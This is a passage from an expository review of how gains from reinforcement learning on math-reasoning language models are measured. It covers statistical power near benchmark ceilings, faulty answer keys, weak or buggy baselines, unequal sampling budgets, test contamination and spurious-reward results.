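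A test isn't necessarily hard for a small model, though. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports 74.4% on AIME 2025 for VibeThinker-1.5B, compared with 26.9% for SmolLM, a model with twice as many parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that its 3-billion-parameter successor scores 94.3% on AIME 2026. They reached that score by fine-tuning on stronger models' solutions and then applying several stages of reinforcement learning. The room for measurable improvement depends on the baseline's score rather than the test's reputation, so a team starting from this model would have little room to improve on AIME, while a team starting from R1-Distill-1.5B would have plenty.

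### The problems that decide a comparison

Suppose two models each answer 500 problems once, with these results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New method right** | 470 | 8 |
| **New method wrong** | 5 | 17 |

The new method scores 95.6% and the baseline 95.0%, a lead of 0.6 points. The two models get the same result on 487 of the problems, so the comparison depends entirely on the other 13.

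If the models were equally good, each of the thirteen would be a coin flip. With b wins for one model and c for the other, the difference b − c would then have a variance of b + c, which gives the test statistic (known as McNemar's test)

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{8-5}{\sqrt{13}}\approx 0.83$$

Thirteen fair coin flips split 8 to 5, or more unevenly, 58% of the time. With thirteen deciding problems, the new method would need to win at least 11 to 2, a lead of 1.8 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (z above 1.96).

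A longer test doesn't help if the extra problems are easy. Adding 5,000 problems that both models solve would shrink the lead to about 0.05 points and leave z unchanged.

When a baseline is close enough to a perfect score, even a perfect model can't beat it by a statistically significant margin. If the baseline misses only five problems, a perfect model wins 5 to 0 on the problems where their results differ. Five fair coins all land the same way one time in sixteen, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With one answer per problem, this limit applies to a baseline that scores 99% on MATH-500 or 83% (25 of 30 problems) on AIME.

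Sampling several answers per problem loosens this limit. If the baseline solves a problem 60% of the time and the new method solves it 90% of the time, the problem counts as a difference of 0.3, whereas one attempt from each would often have produced a tie. But a problem that both models solve every time contributes nothing to the comparison, however many answers are sampled.

### Less noise, but less room

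Noise also shrinks near the ceiling, which is one argument for taking small gains on easy tests seriously. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the standard error of the difference on 500 problems is about 2.2 points when the models score 50%, 1.0 at 95% and 0.4 at 99%. A two-point gain is therefore less than one standard error at 50% and about two at 95%.

A two-point gain may also matter more when a benchmark is nearly solved. Going from 50% to 52% removes 4% of the errors, while going from 95% to 97% removes 40% of them. Someone who relies on the model would notice the second improvement. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of errors rather than the accuracy, because accuracies in the high nineties look alike.

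This is right, and it means that "the test is saturated" is not enough to dismiss a result. The trouble is that the room for improvement shrinks faster than the noise does. Suppose a new method fixes a fraction f of the baseline's errors and adds none of its own. If the baseline's error rate is e on n problems, then b = fen and c = 0, so

$$z=\frac{fen}{\sqrt{fen}}=\sqrt{fen}$$

On 500 problems, a method that halves the errors gets a z of 7.1 if the baseline was wrong 20% of the time, 3.5 if it was wrong 5% of the time, and only 1.6 if it was wrong 1% of the time, though the method is equally impressive in all three cases. A method that fixes a tenth of the errors, which is closer to what a small change to GRPO might do, gets only 1.6 at an error rate of 5%. The gain could be real and worth having, but researchers would need more problems that the baseline gets wrong to show it.

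### Wrong answer keys

The argument from error rates also depends on the remaining errors being the model's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, separates the model's errors from cases where the grading program fails to recognize a correct answer and cases where the problem or its reference solution is faulty. The faults in a test stay the same while models improve, so they make up a growing share of the failures. If ten of 500 problems have wrong reference answers, those ten could account for 10 of 250 failures (4%) for a model that scores 50%, but 10 of 25 failures (40%) for a model that scores 95%.

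The number of errors found in a benchmark depends on how thoroughly people check. *KisMATH* (2025) reviewed the cases where o3 disagreed with the key on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. Vendrow and colleagues sampled fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every sampled question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. They estimated that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faults in the test caused more than half of the apparent failures, but on most of the cleaned tests, every model still made mistakes.

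Some of the errors are trivial. *ASyMOB* (2025) describes a problem in OlympiadBench whose correct answer is ½√x. The key has a stray comma, "½, √x", so an automatic grader can't recognize the right answer. MATH-500 probably has few wrong keys, since o3 scored 99.2%, disagreeing with only about four of them, but graders still make mistakes on it. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that one common grader failed to match two ways of typesetting the fraction ¼, and that both graders it audited rejected "C" where the key had "(C)".

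Many of these errors cancel when two models are compared. If both models give the correct answer and the key is wrong, both lose the point and the gap between them doesn't change. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of reasoning about programs, simulated this by corrupting 15% of its labels. Treating the errors as independent for each model overstated the uncertainty in the difference between two models by two to three times. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image recognition. Accepting additional labels raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but corrected labels mostly preserved the models' ranking (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90).

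A wrong answer key distorts the comparison when it affects one of the problems that separate the two methods. Suppose that on two of the new method's eight wins, the key was wrong, the new method gave the same wrong answer, and the baseline was right. Correcting the key for these two problems, out of 500, changes the result from 8 to 5 in favor of the new method to 7 to 6 in favor of the baseline.

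A model can match a wrong answer in the key by making a natural mistake, or because it saw the key in training. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a reward model that agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, and considers contamination a possible cause. Formatting errors don't reliably cancel out between models either. If one training method happens to teach the notation that the grader expects, its model gains points on problems where notation matters, even if its mathematics is no better.

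### How widespread saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and whether the test data were public. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the uncertainty of that gap:

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}$$

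An index near 1 means the differences among the top five scores are within the noise. The study counts an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

The usual standard error formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. This treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if there were about 22. The gap is 1.0 point, so with their standard error of 3.4 points the index is 0.92, or "very high". With the usual standard error of 0.7 points, the index is 0.14, or "low". In their own sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five categories when n replaces √n, although their order changes little. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on the formula as much as on the benchmarks. The verdict on MATH-500 holds up better, because a gap of 1.4 ordinary standard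 errors isn't significant either.

The index also doesn't measure closeness to the ceiling, the second half of their definition. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated.

Age and size predicted saturation best. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, since more test items make the standard error smaller.

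The study's most surprising result is that keeping the test data private did not stop the top models from bunching together. But the study compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, which is too few to rule out a considerable benefit. The result also doesn't show whether privacy prevents memorization, because a private test can stop models from memorizing its answers and still become too easy for all of them.

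### What pass/fail scoring throws away

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of the problem with saturated benchmarks comes from how they are scored, although the usual response is to build a harder test. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

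One complaint is that a single pass or fail per task is too coarse. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the top ten agents score within 3.6 points of each other, and no two of them differ significantly. For the median agent, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted. They also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of agents that were ranked next to each other and had not been tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighboring agents was mostly noise.

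The other complaint about pass/fail scoring is that it gives no credit for doing better than the passing mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. Its official scoring separates the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues instead gave a pass for matching the median human contestant, the top ten merged into one group, even though nearly half of all runs beat the median. When they raised the passing mark to the contest winner's score, the top ten split into two groups, but 89% of the older models got zero on every problem.

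Their alternative awards credit on a scale. For a measured quantity J, such as running time,

$$s=G\cdot\min\!\left(3,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

where G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. If the starting program takes 8 seconds and the expert's takes 4, an agent that gets it down to 4 seconds scores 1, one that reaches 2 seconds scores 2, and one that reaches 1 second or less scores 3. On ALE-Bench this brought back the three groups. It didn't help everywhere. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail scoring still worked, the graded score separated the top models less well.

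Little in competition mathematics can be graded this way, because no answer can be better than correct. Averaging over many attempts gives each problem a score between 0 and 1, which is a finer measurement, but the maximum is still 1. Token use has no such limit. Dong and colleagues found that six agents with statistically tied scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed more than sevenfold in median token use, and they recommend reporting cost separately from quality. Once accuracy on a test has reached its limit, answer length may be the more informative measurement for an algorithm such as Dr. GRPO, whose developers claim equal accuracy with fewer wasted tokens.

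## Baselines that are scored or trained too weakly

A hard test leaves room for improvement, but a gain on it can still be overstated because the baseline score may be too low. If the evaluation gives the base model too little credit, the gain from training looks too large. If researchers train the baseline badly, for instance with a poor learning rate or faulty software, the gain from the new algorithm looks too large. Both mistakes can be honest, since researchers are more likely to look for a bug when their own method scores badly than when the baseline does.

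### How scoring can depress a base model

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow a test's answer format. Suppose the grading program accepts only an answer inside a box, the format many math prompts specify. A model that works out 27 and ends with "so b is 27" gets no credit. During reinforcement learning, only boxed answers earn a reward, so the model soon learns to box its answers, and its score rises even though its math is no better.

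Other settings can have the same effect. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open base models with plain GRPO and observed that such models often fail to stop when they should. An answer that continues too long may hit the length limit, or the grader may extract the wrong number from the extra text. Complicated prompts also caused trouble, and Zeng and colleagues gave four of the weaker models simpler ones. Including a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) often helps a base model, partly because they show the expected format.

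Unequal settings don't always hurt the base model, though. Zeng and colleagues report two comparisons for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. In single runs, with the base model at temperature 0 and the trained model at 1.0, the score rose from 13.3% to 40.0%. With 32 answers per problem and the same settings for both models, it rose from 8.6% to 24.0%. The base model did better in the first comparison, so temperature 0 hadn't lowered its score. The gain shrank from 26.7 points to 15.4 mainly because the single run had inflated the trained model's score.

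Format correction alone can account for most of a large training gain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied to fill every batch. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. Nearly every other problem they tried on its own also raised the score by about 30 points or more. One of the problems, about the wind pressure on a sail, requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model already gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, and the answer key has 12.8, so the model had very little mathematics to learn from it. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues estimate that only 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain go beyond format correction, which leaves 29 points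 for format. They attribute a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set to format.

An evaluation can also penalize a model for declining to answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions for which the grader could extract no answer. There were 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and only 63 for a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. On the questions that both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, 17.4% and 17.1%. Counting the missing answers as wrong would make the reasoning model look much more knowledgeable. (The same check favors DeepSeek-R1, which beat its non-reasoning counterpart by 34.6% to 27.5% on shared questions.)

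### The critique of seven popular papers

In a 2025 blog post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. One was the single-example paper, and three others rewarded a model for its own confidence. The critics compared each paper's score for its base model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, but did not rerun any models.

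In most of the papers, the reported baseline was well below the other score for the base model. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below it. Chandak and colleagues concluded that better prompts, answer parsing and generation settings could have achieved the same improvement without any training. Some of their comparisons give the base model a few examples in its prompt and the trained model none. They concede that this is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

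Their first case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. A paper on spurious rewards reported 49% for the untrained model, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% and Zeng and colleagues 63.6%. In that paper, training with correct rewards added 28.8 points, raising the score to about 78%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be about 14 points, roughly half as large. Rewarding only the format added 16.4 points, raising the score to about 65%, which is close to what the other two groups measured before any training.

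A commenter objected that this subtracts a baseline measured in one setup from a trained model's score measured in another. If the better setup added 15 points to every model, trained or not, the gain would be as large as the paper had reported. Scoring both models under the same conditions would show whether it is. The commenter also found 49% plausible, because Qwen's own report lists only 55.4% for the model, even with four worked examples.

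The critics replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset. They agreed that rescoring everything in one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models weren't public. They fell back on the narrower claim that if changing the generation settings can raise accuracy, it isn't clear that reinforcement learning has improved reasoning. The commenter, who had first read the post as a takedown, suggested that it instead showed the papers' evidence was insufficient. That conclusion is fairer, because a weak baseline leaves the size of a gain unknown but doesn't prove it is zero.

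The better setup seems to help the untrained model much more than trained ones, as one would expect if training had taught them the format. If it added 15 points to every model's score, a trained model at 78% would rise to 93%. In the evaluation that gave the base model 64.3%, the three models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. This evidence is indirect, because these are not the models from the disputed paper.

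An error in the base model's score mostly affects the measured gain from training. When researchers compare two algorithms, both trained models have usually learned to box their answers, so formatting no longer causes a difference in their scores. After a short training run it still might, because one model may have learned the format faster.

### Two bugs in the baseline's software

Weak training is harder to spot than weak scoring, because the score correctly measures a poor model. The best-documented case involves the standard two-stage recipe for reasoning models, in which researchers first fine-tune the model on solutions written by a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then apply reinforcement learning. From 2025 on, a series of papers proposed blending the stages. LUFFY, for example, adds the stronger model's solutions to the model's own rollouts in GRPO. Many of these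 "mixed-policy" papers reported better results than the two-stage recipe.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to faulty baselines. They found two bugs in the supervised fine-tuning software, neither of which produced an error message.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A batch of training examples is often too big for the graphics processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each one, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and adds up the gradients to make a single update. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can do the update on the computer's main processor, which requires copying the summed gradient there. The faulty code made this copy just once, after the first micro-batch.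 With a batch of 64 solutions in eight micro-batches, the model would learn from only the first eight solutions. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. Limozin and colleagues submitted a fix that moves one line of code, and the maintainers have adopted it.

The other bug was in how several training programs averaged the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all tokens is

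$$\frac{1000\times0.5+4000\times1.0}{5000}=0.9$$

The faulty code averaged the two averages to get 0.75, which gave each token in the smaller mini-batch four times the weight of a token in the larger one. The bug is harmless in pretraining, where programs pack text so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. Solutions to math problems vary in length, so in supervised fine-tuning the bug distorted almost every step.

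Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each bug, running each combination three times. The model averaged 48.3% over six tests with both bugs, 49.1% with only the averaging fixed, 53.4% with only the optimizer fixed and 54.0% with both fixed. Fine-tuning with verl, a separate program that doesn't use DeepSpeed, gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the repaired version works. The averaging bug's effect on the score is uncertain, because fixing it after the optimizer bug added 0.6 points, a little over two standard errors with three runs on each side.

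The DeepSpeed bug affected only the supervised baselines, because the new methods ran in verl. If it had weakened both sides of the comparison, the effects might have roughly cancelled out. The table shows how fixing the bug changes the ranking. The six tests are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The averages for the five mixed methods use the scores reported in their own papers.

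| Method, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| SFT with both bugs | 48.3 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| LUFFY | 52.7 |
| Prefix-RFT | 53.8 |
| HPT | 53.8 |
| SFT with both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
| SRFT | 55.9 |
| Correct SFT, then GRPO | 58.9 |

All five mixed methods beat the buggy baseline. Only SRFT beats correct fine-tuning, which involves no reinforcement learning, and none beats the full two-stage recipe. On the mathematics tests alone, with Minerva Math in place of MMLU-Pro, the two-stage recipe scores 57.0% and SRFT scores 53.2%.

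SRFT's baseline was weak because its developers trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned the model in software without the bugs, it averaged 48.3% with SRFT's settings and 53.8% with the usual ones. The poor settings lowered the score about as much as both bugs together. With the usual settings, SRFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

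A weak baseline can also create false beliefs about a model. Earlier papers had given Llama-3.1-8B a simplified prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full one, but after correct fine-tuning it followed the full prompt easily. On five math tests, the two-stage recipe averaged 43.7% with this model, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5%. The gap is plausible because Llama learns much less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen does, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce correct answers that the model never produces. LUFFY's training reward stayed nearly flat over 500 steps. The exact size of the gap is less reliable, however, because the prompts differed.

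The evidence for the reversal is limited, partly because Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Their runs scored lower than the published versions (46.3% instead of 50.1% on mathematics for LUFFY), so using the published scores in the ranking if anything favors the mixed methods. For the other three, the comparison uses only published scores, and differences in evaluation could shift it by a few points. Limozin and colleagues also could not confirm how ReLIFT and HPT had trained their baselines. All the training used mathematics problems, and on three tests of science and general knowledge SRFT's published average is higher, at 62.5% compared with 59.9%. A mixed method might also still help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which none of the papers tried. There is strong evidence that the published comparisons were unfair, but weaker evidence that mixing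 the two stages is a bad idea.

### Unequal budgets

A fair comparison also gives both models the same number of attempts. A model's Pass@8 can be far above its own Pass@1, so unequal attempts could show a gain even if the two models were identical. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers report Pass@k for the trained model but give the base model far fewer attempts.

They rescored seven published models with the same grader, the same family of prompts and 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3 dropped the most, from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%. STILL-3 fell from 39.3% to 31.5% and DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 38.5%. Hochlehnert and colleagues' independent scores for these models are within about 3 points of the new ones, which is further evidence that all three reported scores were too high.

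Tu and colleagues point out that the budget doesn't explain all of these drops, because the original reports also differed in metric and decoding settings. Of the 14 reported scores in their comparison, eight were higher than the standardized ones and six were lower. DAPO's model, for example, scored 51.6% instead of the reported 50.0%. Unlike in Pass@k, a larger k in avg@k doesn't raise the expected score. Because the comparison covers only trained models, it shows how much a score depends on the setup, but not how much of any training gain would remain under the standardized setup.

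*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their own base models at equal numbers of attempts. Both used the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

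Lucky guesses don't explain the result, although they could account for some successes in so many attempts. An AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include it about 12% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

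They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not give it new ways of reasoning. The crossover supports the first claim better than the second. Some of the evidence for the second claim is thin, such as a check of how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which covered two AIME problems.

Other base models behave differently. Zeng and colleagues found that training raised Mistral-Small-24B's Pass@k on AIME 2024 and AMC by 13 to 30 points for every k up to 128. Yue and colleagues tested several of the Qwen and Llama models from that study, but not Mistral-Small-24B, so both results may be right. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no consistent decline in Pass@k.

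Even where the base model overtakes the trained one, its advantage is hard to use. Pass@128 counts a problem as solved if any of 128 answers is correct, but a person with a new problem has no answer key to pick out the correct one. Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts is a good way to test whether training has taught a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the training gain in Pass@1 is real either way.

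Methods being compared also need equal training budgets, and an equal number of steps doesn't ensure this. DAPO replaces groups that give no learning signal, so each step requires more rollouts, 1.8 times as many as plain GRPO in one comparison. Limozin and colleagues cut the reinforcement learning stage of the two-stage recipe from 500 steps to 50 and raised the learning rate. The shortened recipe used a little over half of LUFFY's computation but still averaged 55.6% on the mathematics tests, more than any mixed method, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the mixed methods' lower scores.

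### A significant gain over a weak baseline

Repeating a comparison doesn't fix a poor baseline. Let D be the gain that a new method would show if researchers trained and scored both sides well. Let $b_{\text{old}}$ be the points that the baseline loses to avoidable faults, and $b_{\text{new}}$ the points that the new method loses to them. The measured gain D̂ is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D]=D+b_{\text{old}}-b_{\text{new}}$$

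More training runs and more answers per problem shrink the random error in D̂ but do not change the two b terms. For example, the buggy version of supervised fine-tuning scored 48.3%, which was 5.7 points too low, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points over three runs.

A more recent algorithm shows how this can affect a paper with careful statistics. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. Its method, AVSPO, adds made-up rewards to such a group when calculating the mean and standard deviation. With six made-up rewards added to a group of eight, eight wrong answers get an advantage of −0.73 each instead of 0, and eight correct answers get +0.73. In the paper's runs, this cut the share of groups without a signal from 28–45% to 11–18%.

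They trained four Qwen2.5 models with five seeds per method, which is more seeds than most papers use. AVSPO beat GRPO in all eight comparisons, by 5.6 to 9.6 points, with every p-value at 0.012 or below. For the 1.5-billion-parameter math model, the lead on MATH-500 is about ten standard errors. Luck is not a plausible explanation for gaps of this size. All sixteen five-seed averages equal the scores in the main table to the decimal, although the paper describes that table as single runs, so the table presumably shows the averages.

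However, the GRPO baseline is weak. The last column of the table gives scores that other researchers got by training the same base models with plain GRPO. The MATH-500 score for the math model comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other scores come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Base model and test | Untrained | GRPO | AVSPO | GRPO elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH-500 | 6.8 | 24.6 | 31.4 | 34.4 |
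| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 41.1 | 35.2 | 44.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 67.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 80.2 | 49.8 | 59.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 42.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 66.3 | 52.6 | 61.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 89.2 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 94.4 |

In all five cases where a published score for plain GRPO is available from elsewhere, it is higher than AVSPO's. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, all four models scored lower after GRPO training than before it, one of them by 30 points, and three also scored lower after AVSPO. By contrast, GSM8K scores rose for all ten base models that Zeng and colleagues trained. Part of the drop may come from scoring, because He and colleagues gave each untrained model the better of its results with two prompts, which is the opposite of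 the fault in the seven papers.

The setups differ in ways that favor the higher scores. He and colleagues trained on 500 problems and limited sequences to 1,024 tokens. Zeng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems. Wang and colleagues used 1,209, allowed answers of up to 3,072 tokens and sampled 1,024 answers at every step. The scores in the last column show that the baseline was far from the best GRPO can do with these models. They don't show that GRPO is better than AVSPO, which might also have done better with more data and longer answers.

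The five seeds show that AVSPO beats GRPO when both train briefly on a small set of problems with short answers, which could be useful to someone with a small budget. They don't show whether AVSPO would improve a well-trained GRPO model. It might not, if it mainly speeds up learning that ordinary GRPO would complete anyway. Testing this would require adding the made-up rewards to a setup like Zeng and colleagues' and checking whether the 14-billion-parameter model exceeds 80.2% on MATH-500. Running more seeds in the original setup would only give a more precise measure of AVSPO's lead over a weak version of GRPO.

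## Test problems the model has already seen

Even with a well-trained baseline, a comparison can mislead if the base model's pretraining data included the test problems. This contamination is likely whenever a test is older than the model, because developers pretrain on web text, where competition problems often appear with full solutions. Much of the debate about contamination in reinforcement learning began with the unexpected success of one experiment.

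### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the answer checker with a coin flip. Every answer, right or wrong, had a 50% chance of earning a reward. After 300 steps the model's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to about 71%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more. Other spurious rewards worked too. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer with something in a box added 13.8. (An earlier draft, the one Chandak and colleagues criticized for its low baseline, had slightly different figures.)

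GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so it penalizes the answers that lose the coin flip. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalized ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain the coin flip's success.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the rewards that didn't use the true answers changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

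Shao and colleagues' explanation is that training brings out useful habits from pretraining. Their main example is what they call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code followed by made-up output, since the model couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this switch would have raised the score by about 10 points to 59.5%, nearly half of the observed gain.

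Direct tests support part of this account. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, though the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. But code can't be the whole explanation, because the MATH-500 score rose as much as before when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python. They present code reasoning as a case study, and found that discouraging repetitive text also helped this model.

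### Finishing a problem from its first few words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the habit was recall. They cut a problem off partway, let the model continue the text, and checked whether it reproduced the missing part word for word. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given this opening, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as in the original, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

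The table shows what happened when the models saw the first 60% of each problem. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the problem exactly | Llama-3.1-8B completes it exactly | Qwen answers correctly from the full problem | Qwen answers correctly from the first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 0 | 53.0 | 43.4 |
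| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The first column is hard to explain without contamination. A good mathematician can't guess the exact wording of the second half of a problem, and Qwen couldn't either when the problems were newer than the model. It solved four of the thirty AIME problems from 2024 whether or not it saw the whole problem. On the 2025 problems, it solved five with the full text and none without it.

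The answer columns are weaker evidence than the completion columns. Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen's 53.6% on partial MATH-500 problems with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but that Llama model correctly answers only 1.6% of the complete problems, so it was bound to do badly on partial ones too. Its instruction-tuned version correctly answers 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the partial ones, so either some answers can be guessed or Llama has also seen some of the problems.

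A model may have seen the test problems even if its completion rate is low. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but Qwen3-14B, which is the same model after further training, completed only 7.4%. The further training probably made the model less likely to continue a text, and it may still have memorized the answers.

These results help explain why LIMR, a model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat its base model on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. The base model's training data probably included some of the 2024 problems, although LIMR's developers may also have used those problems to choose their settings.

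### How much of the gain is the prompt template

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score of 49.4% is surprisingly low if the model already knew so many answers. Wu and colleagues traced this largely to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Base models have not been trained on such conversations. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% without the template and 50.6% with it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.6% without it and 40.0% with it. The instruction-tuned version of the math model, which was trained with the template, scored 83.6% without it and 82.2% with it.

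Shao and colleagues started from the low score. Training with random rewards raised it to about 70.8%, slightly below what the untrained model scores without the template. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, about 6 points above that untrained score. The 6-point difference is a rough estimate because the two scores come from different setups. Still, Wu and colleagues have good reason to conclude that much of the apparent training gain is adaptation to the template.

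The starting score is also easy to change. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. Better formatting doesn't account for this, because the share of answers that the grader could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. Another prompt made 93.1% of the answers readable but gave a lower score, 61.6%. A 21-point gain from training with random rewards is less surprising given that irrelevant text can add 19 points.

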